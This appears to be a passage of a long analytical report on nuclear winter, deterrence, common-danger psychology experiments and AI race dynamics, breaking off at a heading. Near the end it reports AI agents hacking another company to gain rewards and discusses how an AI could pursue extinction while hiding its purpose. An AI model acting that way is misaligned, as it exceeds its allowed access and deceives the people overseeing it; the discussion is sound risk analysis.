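A nuclear explosion over a city would start fires across many square kilometres. These could merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air would carry black soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can remain for years, because no rain falls there and sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further. Winds would spread this soot around the world. It would block sunlight, cooling the land and reducing rainfall, while ozone loss would let in more ultraviolet light. Crops would then fail even in countries that had stayed out of the war.

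Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, and four colleagues published the first calculation of this whole chain in *Science* in December 1983. The study is usually called TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, credit it above all with counting the soot from city fires, which Pentagon experts admitted they had never considered. The group estimated that 100 megatons could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, put the combined yield of the American and Soviet arsenals at 13,000 megatons, so less than 1 per cent of it might be enough. Earlier nuclear tests had not chilled the planet because the superpowers had spread them over many years and carried them out over deserts, atolls and tundra, where they started no fires.

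In the same *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan argued that a first strike would be self-defeating. According to Ross's (2025) summary in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, he reasoned that the United States could destroy the Soviet Union, suffer little retaliation and still be ruined by the smoke from Soviet cities. The arsenals would then be far larger than any government could safely use, and Sagan wanted both sides to cut them quickly to a level that could not cause such a catastrophe. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, put that level at perhaps 500 to 2,000 warheads worldwide.

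Sagan's critics disliked the publicity campaign as much as the conclusion. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reported that the organisers of the conference that announced the findings had hired a public-relations agency and spent $100,000. The conference took place two months before the peer-reviewed article appeared. The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but argued that too much was uncertain. Other Livermore researchers confirmed the study's conclusions qualitatively and said its authors deserved credit despite the open questions.

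Later studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme cooling, and interest faded when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others applied newer climate models to the smaller arsenals of the day and to a possible war between India and Pakistan. Robock and Toon called the result "self-assured destruction", a pun on mutual assured destruction, because a nuclear attack could destroy the attacker even if the enemy did not retaliate. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) gives the main estimates from this work.

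| Weapons exploded | Soot in the atmosphere | Fall in average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100, each the size of the Hiroshima bomb | 5 million tonnes | about 1.25°C |
| About 1,200, American and Russian | 50 million tonnes | about 4°C |
| About 4,000, American and Russian | 150 million tonnes | about 8°C |

Even the smallest of these wars could cut harvests in China and the American Midwest by 10 to 30 per cent. By comparison, the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C and caused serious food shortages in 1816, the "Year Without a Summer". In 2022, Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that up to five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

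Nuclear winter would not necessarily cause human extinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a war after which temperatures in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia would fall below freezing every day for one to three years. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and Robock himself expects some people to survive, especially in Australia and New Zealand. The distinction hardly matters for self-deterrence, because a US president who expected a nuclear war to end American farming would already have enough reason to hold back.

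### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Most of the dispute is about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the atmosphere, which the climate models take as an input. Nearly everyone agrees that the Earth would cool sharply if tens of millions of tonnes reached the stratosphere. Baum is reassured that two research groups got similar answers from different climate models, but their agreement is little evidence about the amount of soot, because the standard India–Pakistan studies assume that five million tonnes would rise into the atmosphere.

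In 2018 scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled the fires and concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause global cooling of this kind. They challenged earlier assumptions about how much material would burn and what sort of soot it would give off. But smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 climbed to 23 kilometres as sunlight heated it, and some remained in the stratosphere for more than eight months. This shows that smoke can rise by itself once it is high enough, but not how much soot a modern city would produce, since concrete buildings burn very differently from forests.

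Ross points out that university and civilian government scientists have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, whose employers benefit from a large arsenal, have tended to doubt it. He is right to be suspicious, but Sagan's group also had a motive, since it wanted disarmament and sought publicity for that purpose. We can't work out how much of a city would burn from either side's motives.

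The US Congress ordered an independent review in 2021. The result, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the question. The committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the collapse of food markets and found large uncertainties at every one, which accumulate. Researchers know much less about the combustible material in cities than in forests. They also don't know how much soot would be lost to rain as it rose, or how well firefighters could work after an attack. The committee criticised earlier studies for assuming the use of whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. It proposed that future studies model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. It did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, the danger that Russell and Einstein had stressed. A United Nations panel is due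 to report in 2027.

From this evidence, a government could reasonably conclude that a large nuclear war might starve its own people, and that nobody can say how likely this is. That may be enough to deter a cautious leader. But nuclear winter is far from having the certainty that was supposed to make Kahn's machine a deterrent.

### Why a suicidal weapon makes a weaker threat

If nuclear winter would make using nuclear weapons suicidal even without retaliation, a first strike looks worse. But a victim who retaliated would add to the same cloud of soot, so an attacker may expect no retaliation. In *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, the RAND analyst J. J. Gertler (1985) wrote that nuclear winter would radically affect both targeting and the theory of deterrence. He worried that the Soviet Union, which had larger conventional forces, might invade Western Europe in the belief that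 the United States was too afraid of nuclear winter to use its nuclear weapons.

Suppose an attacker would lose 100 units if the other side retaliated, and it sees an even chance of retaliation. Its expected loss is 50. Both sides then learn about nuclear winter, and the attacker now puts the chance of retaliation at one in ten, which cuts its expected loss from retaliation to 10. Deterrence is stronger overall only if the attacker expects to lose more than 40 units from the smoke of its own strike.

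If nuclear winter would be as bad as Robock and Toon fear, the attacker would lose far more than 40 from the smoke and would hold back even if it expected no retaliation. But if the attacker doesn't believe in nuclear winter and knows that its victim does, it ignores the smoke and expects to lose only 10. Gertler's invader would make the same calculation, because tanks crossing a border put no soot in the stratosphere. Scouras and colleagues conclude that each side wants the other to fear nuclear winter but would rather not fear it itself. This gives governments a reason to keep quiet about the danger even if they believe in it.

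After an enormous first strike, the victim would have less to lose by firing back. It would already be facing years of cold and hunger because of the attacker's weapons, and the National Academies committee notes that the dimming of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Fear of nuclear winter therefore weakens the threat to answer an all-out attack much less than the threat to answer an invasion or a small nuclear attack, which was less credible to begin with.

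### The Cambridge survey of 2023

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tested how information about nuclear winter affects support for retaliation. He surveyed 3,000 people online in January 2023, half in Britain and half in the United States. Half of each national group answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics about its effects. Everyone then read invented news stories in which Ukraine fired 40 missiles deep into Russia, and Russia responded by exploding three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants said how far they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

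| | Support for a nuclear strike, without the graphics | With the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

Support therefore fell by about a sixth in the United States and a seventh in Britain. Ingram describes all his quoted results as statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, but a standard test on these counts does not support this for either country alone. If the graphics had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time in the American sample and 15 per cent in the British one. Combining the two samples lowers the figure to about 2 per cent, below the usual 5 per cent limit.

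Ingram found a larger effect among supporters of the governing parties. Support for a nuclear strike fell from 24.6 to 15.8 per cent among American Democrats and from 33.3 to 22.3 per cent among British Conservatives. The number of Democrats in favour fell by 30, from 96 to 66, but the American total fell by only 27, so the number in favour among all other Americans rose slightly. There is no obvious reason why nuclear winter should frighten only Democrats, and a survey with many subgroups will usually show a few large differences by chance.

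The graphics also showed deaths from the explosions, so nuclear winter may not have been what changed people's minds. ScienceAlert (2023) noted that the report had not been peer reviewed. Most people opposed a nuclear strike even without seeing the graphics, whereas 84 per cent of British participants and 78 per cent of American participants supported a push for global sanctions.

Still, support for retaliation fell modestly in the combined results, as expected from the dilemma. The survey described an attack on Ukraine, so its results apply most directly to threats made on behalf of another country. Ingram did not ask whether the same information would make people less willing to strike first, which is the benefit Sagan hoped for.

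### Whether the fear changed what governments did

President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the leaders who ended the Cold War arms race, both talked about nuclear winter. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that a single volcano had once brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader a month later, said in an interview in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ingram thinks there is strong evidence that the idea influenced both men, while Baum writes only of an apparent influence on policy.

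Reagan's officials treated nuclear winter as a public relations problem. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that deterrence and Reagan's planned missile shield remained sound. The White House science adviser called the report "mostly mush". Malhotra and Jaworek found in declassified files that some officials had understood that the science could undermine nuclear strategy, and so played it down in public. NATO stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war. *Nuclear Winter*, a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office, recorded the administration's view that changing policy would be premature.

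Scouras and colleagues put the world total at about 70,000 warheads at the Cold War peak and about 13,000 by 2023, a fall of more than 80 per cent, but the timing fits politics better than the influence of nuclear winter research. The American stockpile had been shrinking since 1967, long before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, while the Soviet one kept growing for about three years after TTAPS. Most of the reduction came after 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and neither side could afford, or saw much need for, what it had built. Governments that feared nuclear winter would also have had a reason to get below Sagan's threshold, but they stopped at several times that level.

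Scouras and colleagues believe that no nuclear state has changed its war plans because of nuclear winter. Warheads did become smaller, which people worried about soot would want, but mainly because missiles became more accurate and no longer needed such large explosions. Romero (1984) had already observed in *Nuclear winter*, another RAND paper, that many of the changes nuclear winter might call for were under way before TTAPS. Outsiders cannot see classified plans, and a president's private fear would not appear in them anyway. Gorbachev's testimony therefore deserves some weight, although he gave it years later, and a failing economy and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster also pushed him towards disarmament. Fear of nuclear winter may have made him keener on a policy that he had other good reasons to adopt.

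Governments have shown little more interest since then. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2024 to set up its new panel, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained.

### Winter-safe deterrence

In 2015 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, proposed keeping deterrence but removing the danger to everyone else. He called this "winter-safe deterrence", meaning military force that satisfies the nuclear states without risking a global catastrophe. Because nobody knows how well societies would cope with even a mild nuclear winter, he set a cautious limit of 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world. Five to ten countries could have five to ten each.

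Most estimates of the smallest arsenal a country needs for deterrence fall between 100 and 500 weapons, so Baum looked for other weapons to fill the gap. He ruled out contagious diseases because they could cause a global catastrophe of their own. He thought the most promising options were non-contagious biological weapons such as anthrax, neutron bombs and nuclear electromagnetic weapons. A neutron bomb set off at about 900 metres would kill people with radiation but start few fires. An electromagnetic weapon, exploded much higher, would wreck electrical equipment. Baum called his analysis tentative and admitted that he had said little about whether governments would accept such a plan.

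The biological option drew most of the criticism. In a debate held by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Brett Edwards, who researches biological weapons at the University of Bath, warned of their "false allure". Scouras and colleagues object that such weapons are largely uncontrollable and illegal, and may be even more repugnant than nuclear ones. Biological weapons could also fail Baum's own tests, which are that a deterrent must be visible and that the enemy must have no good defence against it. A rival that knew which germ a state had could stockpile antibiotics or vaccines, but the state would have trouble frightening anyone if it kept the germ secret. Neutron bombs could fail the second test too, because people can shelter from them behind thick concrete. Baum replied in *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons* (2015) that the idea might well prove infeasible, but that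 large arsenals threaten a catastrophe from which civilisation might never recover.

The limit of 50 is also risky, because a country with ten warheads would have one left after an attack that destroyed nine, and a rival that had secretly kept 20 more would suddenly dominate it. Baum recognises the danger of a pre-emptive attack, so he wants the substitute weapons. But if they worked as he hopes, they would also remove the restraint Sagan pointed to, since a government that could destroy its enemy without harming its own harvest would again have only retaliation to fear.

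## Whether a common danger makes enemies less hostile: the experiments

Ronald Reagan worried about nuclear winter, but he also liked to imagine a danger that neither superpower had made. On 4 December 1985, two weeks after he first met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva, he told pupils at a Maryland high school about their private talks. He had asked Gorbachev to think how easy their task would be if a species from another planet suddenly threatened the world. "We'd forget all the little local differences that we have between our countries," he told the pupils (Reagan Foundation, *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School*, 1985). He repeated the idea to the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1987 and added that war was an alien force already among them (Reagan Library, 1987).

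Psychologists can test on a small scale whether a common danger makes enemies less hostile. They remind some people of a danger that everyone faces, give others a neutral task, and compare how the two groups then feel about an enemy or outsiders.

Reagan's claim could be true for either of two reasons. First, a common danger may give enemies a shared goal that each needs the other's help to reach. If so, hostility should fall only where the two sides have to work together. Second, an outsider may change whom people count as "we". Psychologists call this the *common ingroup identity model*, and it builds on Gordon Allport's point in 1954 that the same person belongs to a family, a country and a species. On this view, hostility could fall without any joint work, because Russians and Americans would seem alike compared with aliens.

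### Sherif's summer camps

The classic evidence that shared goals reduce hostility comes from a 1954 experiment at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp there. The boys were white, Protestant and middle class, and did not know one another. The staff divided them into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept the groups apart for about a week. They then held a tournament with prizes that only one group could win. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, the Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin, and the staff had to break up fights.

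Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, and some of the meals turned into food fights. Sherif then set problems that neither group could solve alone. The staff secretly blocked the camp's water supply, and boys from both groups searched for the fault. Later they pooled their money to hire a film and all pulled on a rope to start a stalled truck. Hostility faded over several days. By the end, Eagles made up 36 per cent of the Rattlers' choices of friends, up from 6 per cent, and the Eagles' choices of Rattlers rose from about 7 to 23 per cent.

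The Robbers Cave study had only two groups and no comparison camp where the boys just had more time to calm down. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) also describes an attempt in New York State that Sherif abandoned the year before. The boys there had made friends before the staff separated them, and when the staff damaged their belongings to provoke a quarrel, the boys began to suspect the adults. The British psychologist Michael Billig had earlier pointed out that Robbers Cave contained a third group, the adults, who held all the power and arranged both the war and the peace. Governments have no such group above them to arrange problems that suit cooperation.

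Sherif had tried something closer to Reagan's idea at a camp in 1949, when he had two hostile groups join forces against an outside team. This reduced the hostility, but he came to distrust the method because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts. The water shortage at Robbers Cave avoided this problem. Unlike many common dangers, it was also one that neither group could escape alone or use against the other.

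### Reminders of death

Much of the evidence against Reagan's claim comes from research on *terror management theory*, which holds that people control their fear of death partly by believing in a culture that will outlive them. Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2015) explain in *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* that people with other beliefs are threatening because they cast doubt on this protective belief. A reminder of death should therefore make people harsher towards outsiders. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and the rest write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain.

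In *Mortality Salience, Martyrdom, and Military Might*, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues (2006) tested whether thinking about death changes support for political violence. In the first experiment, about 40 Iranian students judged a fellow student who either supported or opposed suicide attacks on the United States. Students who had written about dental pain preferred the opponent, while those who had written about death preferred the supporter. In the second experiment, with American students, thinking about their own death raised support for extreme military measures, but only among conservatives. These measures included the use of nuclear weapons, which existential fear is supposed to discourage.

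Hirschberger and colleagues (2015) asked Israelis about retaliation against Hamas and an attack on Iran. Reminders of death made people think more about what the enemy deserved. This motive was associated with support for violence, while calculations of cost and benefit were not. Deterrence depends on such calculations, so it may work less well on people who are thinking about justice.

Pyszczynski also led the best-known study supporting the common-danger idea. Foreign Policy's *Terror Management* directly linked this research to Reagan's remark, and suggested that a warming climate might have the effect he imagined an alien threat would have. According to Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War*, the 2012 paper reported three experiments. In one, researchers asked 56 American students about a possible war with Iran. Those who had thought about their own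 death supported war more, but the increase disappeared if they had also imagined the effects of global climate change.

If the researchers divided the 56 students evenly among four conditions, each group had 14 people. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects, of about one standard deviation (roughly the distance between a typical person's answer and the average). Thinking about climate change also only removed the extra support for war that thoughts of death had produced. This doesn't show that it makes people more peaceful when they haven't just been thinking about death.

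In January 2009, during an Israeli invasion of Gaza, the researchers ran another experiment with 100 Muslim students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. The students rated statements, including one that they needed to find a way to live in peace with the Jews, and answered 11 questions about whether all people share a human bond. Thinking about death and climate change together raised support for peace among students who felt this bond strongly and slightly lowered support among those who felt it weakly. A common danger seems to have moved people further in the direction they already leaned. This reading is uncertain because the students answered the questions about humanity last, so the earlier tasks could have changed their answers.

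A newer and larger study, King and Williamson's (2024) conference poster *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, points the other way. It reported that among 273 college-age people, reminders of death and reminders of climate change each increased hostility to outsiders and reduced concern about the environment.

Reminders of death may have less effect than the theory predicts. Twenty-one laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project repeated a classic experiment in which thoughts of death had made Americans prefer a patriotic essay, and the combined results showed no such effect. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had tested too few people. *Not so terrifying after all?*, published in 2023, reported another set of failed replications. These failures weaken the claim that fear of death makes people warlike. They also weaken the 2012 finding, because thinking about climate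 change can cancel an increase in hostility only if reminders of death cause one.

### Robots as the outsiders

Robots are more like Reagan's aliens than climate change is, because people can think of robots as another kind of being. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with about 3,000 people, which measured attitudes to immigrants and to people of another race, religion or sexual orientation.

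| Study | People | What differed between participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Their own anxiety about robots | More anxiety went with slightly less prejudice (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | An article calling robots here to stay, or a fad | Prejudice about 0.2 standard deviations lower; one of three measures not significant |
| 3 | 599 | Rating a humanoid robot as well as human groups, or only human groups | Human outsiders rated 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
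| 4 | 729 | Paying bonuses in an imaginary community with robots, or without | Black workers received $1.29 less than white ones, instead of $4.67 less |
| 5 | 583 | An essay about robots, or about anxiety or breakfast | No overall effect on prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | A text about robots in society, or a neutral one | Human outsiders rated 5.2 points higher |

The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations. If we randomly picked one person who had been thinking about robots and one who had not, the first would be less prejudiced about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if thinking about robots made no difference.

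Some of the designs could produce such a gap without any wider sense of "we". Someone who has to imagine a robot as a surgeon or a son-in-law may rate an immigrant higher by comparison. The text in Study 6 told people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots spread, which comes close to suggesting the answer. In the regressions for Study 1, the researchers first subtracted each person's average answer. After that subtraction, anyone who scores above zero on robots must score below zero on something else, which helps create the negative link the researchers were looking for.

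The studies test the proposed mechanism. In Study 5, participants sorted a dozen human groups into boxes. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in the same box as themselves than other participants did, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But prejudice did not fall overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task distracted people or that the result was a fluke. Study 6 used a simpler measure and found the expected fall in prejudice.

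Danger may have had little to do with these results. Participants in Study 4 were told that robots lived beside humans with roughly equal status, and the pay gap still shrank. The paper concludes that a sense of threat is unnecessary for the effect, although in VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism*, Castelo described robots as a common threat to all humans. If the paper is right, the aliens in Reagan's story would unite people by their strangeness, even without an invasion.

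People who see machines as a threat to their jobs may become more hostile to other people. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reported twelve studies with more than 31,000 people. Surveys from Europe and the United States between 1986 and 2017 linked worry about automation to dislike of immigrants. In one experiment on layoffs, automation led people to discriminate more against immigrant workers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* gives two likely reasons: native-born workers see immigrants as rivals for the remaining jobs, and automation unsettles a culture that prizes hard work and self-reliance.

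Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, across 37 nations. Open prejudice had grown more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of the link. They suggest that seeing a humanoid worker on a production line makes people think of themselves as human, whereas a self-checkout till makes them worry about a shortage of work. This would explain why the two sets of results conflict, but they had not tested it. I'd give the national data more weight than the essays about robots when predicting how a real technology will affect politics, although such data cannot prove that automation caused the prejudice.

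### When fear calms and when it inflames

Eva Jonas and Immo Fritsche reviewed the terror management research in *Destined to die but not to wage war* (2013) to explain why reminders of death sometimes produce aggression and sometimes fairness, or even approval of pacifism. They argue that fear makes people hold on to whatever gives their lives a meaning beyond death. This can lead them to defend their nation when they are thinking mainly of the standards of a nation under attack, or to keep more firmly to tolerance or peace when those are the standards they have in mind. The response also depends on how they perceive the threat, and on whether something else has already met their need to feel part of a thing that will last.

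This fits the results for the Palestinian students well, since those who already valued a common humanity became more conciliatory. It also suggests that one warning about superintelligence could have opposite effects, depending on how it is framed. A headline that Chinese and American scientists both fear losing control could lead readers to think as members of one species, whereas a headline that China will build superintelligence first could lead them to think as Americans. The model is weak because it has so many conditions that it can explain almost any result afterwards. It would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict, before running a test, which warnings will calm people.

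An experiment that measures attitudes straight after a warning could miss the hostile part of the response. In scilog's *From anxiety to action*, Jonas says that a threat such as climate change only later leads to defensive reactions, including denigrating others.

Most of these experiments also ask people about their own death rather than human extinction. *How Is Existential Threat Related to Intergroup Conflict?* (Hirschberger and colleagues, 2016) separates fear of personal death from fear of collective annihilation. The distinction matters for extinction because, according to terror management theory, people take comfort in a nation that will survive them. No nation would survive extinction, so in principle clinging to one should bring less comfort. The experiments on personal death cannot show whether people who hear about extinction respond this way, and the question remains open.

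### Surveys about AI and rival powers

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, ran the closest test of Reagan's claim for AI, surveying a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that the United States and China might be starting an AI arms race, then gave some people one of three short news articles. The first urged America to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation. Everyone then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China even if that meant losing some of its advantage.

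Neither the appeal to common humanity nor the nationalist article had a detectable effect on either answer. The Musk article lowered support for military investment but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. GovAI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, puts the fall at 27 per cent, while the survey's executive summary describes it as slight. Many Americans also saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, and 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI, so a frightened public could support both talks and an arms race.

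Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in three experiments. Headlines about existential danger made people worry more about catastrophe, and no less about harms such as bias and misinformation. Messages can therefore raise fear, at least briefly, but the experiments did not test whether that fear changes feelings about a foreign rival. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which uses surveys from five countries, argues that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

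Two surveys measured some relevant attitudes but don't settle whether a common danger makes enemies less hostile. Before its experiment began, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI was a risk and whether their country should help solve global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. The answers can therefore show whether people who worry about AI also tend to support international cooperation, but not whether the worry causes that support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, asked about existential threats and support for military AI, and has the same limit.

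American polls show wishes that may conflict. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Yet in an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Voters could accept a smaller lead for the sake of safety at home without trusting China.

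*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small experiment with 42 readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common subject. About half of them first imagined being the American president as China prepared to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. They then put the chance that the two countries would one day pause AI development together at 19 per cent, against 13 per cent among the others. Their estimates for three other kinds of cooperation were also 5 to 9 points higher. But 38 per cent of those who read the scenario authorised an immediate military strike on China. The experiment measured whether participants expected cooperation, not whether they supported it. Two later experiments with about 40 Americans each found no significant change in attitudes to cooperation.

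### From students to governments

Because these experiments assign participants at random, they can show that a reminder changed people's answers, but the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect in politics. Participants usually respond soon after a single prompt and lose nothing by being wrong, while a president hears competing warnings for months and may lose an election or a war. Prejudice is also only loosely related to war, since someone with no prejudice against Chinese people can still want more missiles aimed at China.

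The use of students and online volunteers may be less of a problem than it looks. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups mostly reacted alike. Leaders also depend to some degree on public opinion, through which Pyszczynski's team hoped that awareness of shared dangers might bring peace. The larger difference is that a leader has to consider what an opponent will do next, which a student filling in a questionnaire about Iran doesn't have to do.

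In experiments where groups can harm each other, fear of being attacked can affect how they behave. *What Makes People Go to War?* (2016) found that groups attacked largely to defend themselves against a possible threat from the other side. When the researchers removed that threat, aggression fell sharply and the groups reached full peace. A common danger leaves each side able to hurt the other, so this motive for attack would remain unless the rivals also became less threatening to each other.

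## How AI extinction risk differs from nuclear war, and why its size may not stop a race

Fear of what the other side might do can also drive a race to build AI. A government that decides against a nuclear attack will usually escape the retaliation it feared, but one that stops building advanced AI for fear of losing control may gain much less, because a rival's system could still cause the disaster. It may therefore have less reason to hold back, even if it is just as frightened. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when fear would restrain a race, and one concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

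### Five differences between the dangers

| | Nuclear retaliation | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone seen the harm? | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No, only much smaller failures |
| How certain is it? | Nearly certain if the enemy fires | Experts disagree widely |
| How fast does it come? | Within hours | Perhaps within days, perhaps over decades |
| Must an enemy choose it? | Yes | No |
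| Does a prize come with the risk? | Only if a first strike disarms the enemy | Yes, possibly an enormous one |

Governments know from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so the evidence comes from smaller failures. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. They take it as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards they were trained to seek. Officials could see the incident as an early warning, or be reassured that people noticed and stopped it. The contrast with nuclear weapons is weaker for extinction risk, because nobody has seen a nuclear winter either.

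Experts also disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI system could seek power and still be weak enough for people to switch off. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, the main uncertainty is whether the enemy will fire, and hardly anyone doubts that an attack would destroy cities.

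The speed of an AI disaster is uncertain too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists several routes to catastrophe, some of them slow. In one, every AI system does what its owner wants, but competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions until people can no longer take them back. There might never be a moment like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when two leaders could see the danger and step away from it. A sudden loss of control might not allow one either, so in both cases fear has to restrain companies and governments early, when the danger is hardest to see.

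Like fallout, an AI accident would not depend on an enemy's resolve. That seems to make loss of control the better deterrent, but it also means that anyone careless enough could cause a disaster without intending to. A 2020 study found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, the total chance would be about 40 per cent. A government that closed its own project would lower it only to about 37 per cent.

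The most important difference may be what the winner gains. A successful nuclear attack would remove an enemy, but it would not cure diseases or make the attacker's economy grow. Advanced AI might do both and also bring military dominance. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth between $17 trillion and $26 trillion a year to the world economy. Governments would want many of these benefits even if they had no rivals, whereas without a rival they would rarely have a reason to fight a nuclear war.

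### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes a sceptical case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if a few thousand people survived to rebuild the species.

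The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. But the team thought an AI could probably kill nearly everyone by combining several diseases, if it could also reach communities that isolated themselves. It could also make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year.

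The hypothesis did not fully hold, and Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society had collapsed. He thinks none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four abilities. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

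Rendall and colleagues would dispute that a superintelligence must aim at extinction to cause it. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill to build a dam, without malice towards ants. A superintelligence might similarly destroy what people need to live while pursuing some other aim. Vermeer's team also looked only at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and a superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. This last objection is hard to test, because it can be made against any list of methods. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar complaint about the whole debate, asking how anyone can usefully define something that people by hypothesis cannot conceive of.

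As with nuclear winter, whether the last few thousand people would survive matters little for restraint. Vermeer's team also left out futures in which people survive but lose control of what happens to them. His argument is more relevant to probability, because officials may reasonably think a disaster less likely if it requires an AI to do four difficult things. A less likely disaster reduces the expected value of winning the race less.

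### Why racing teams cut safety

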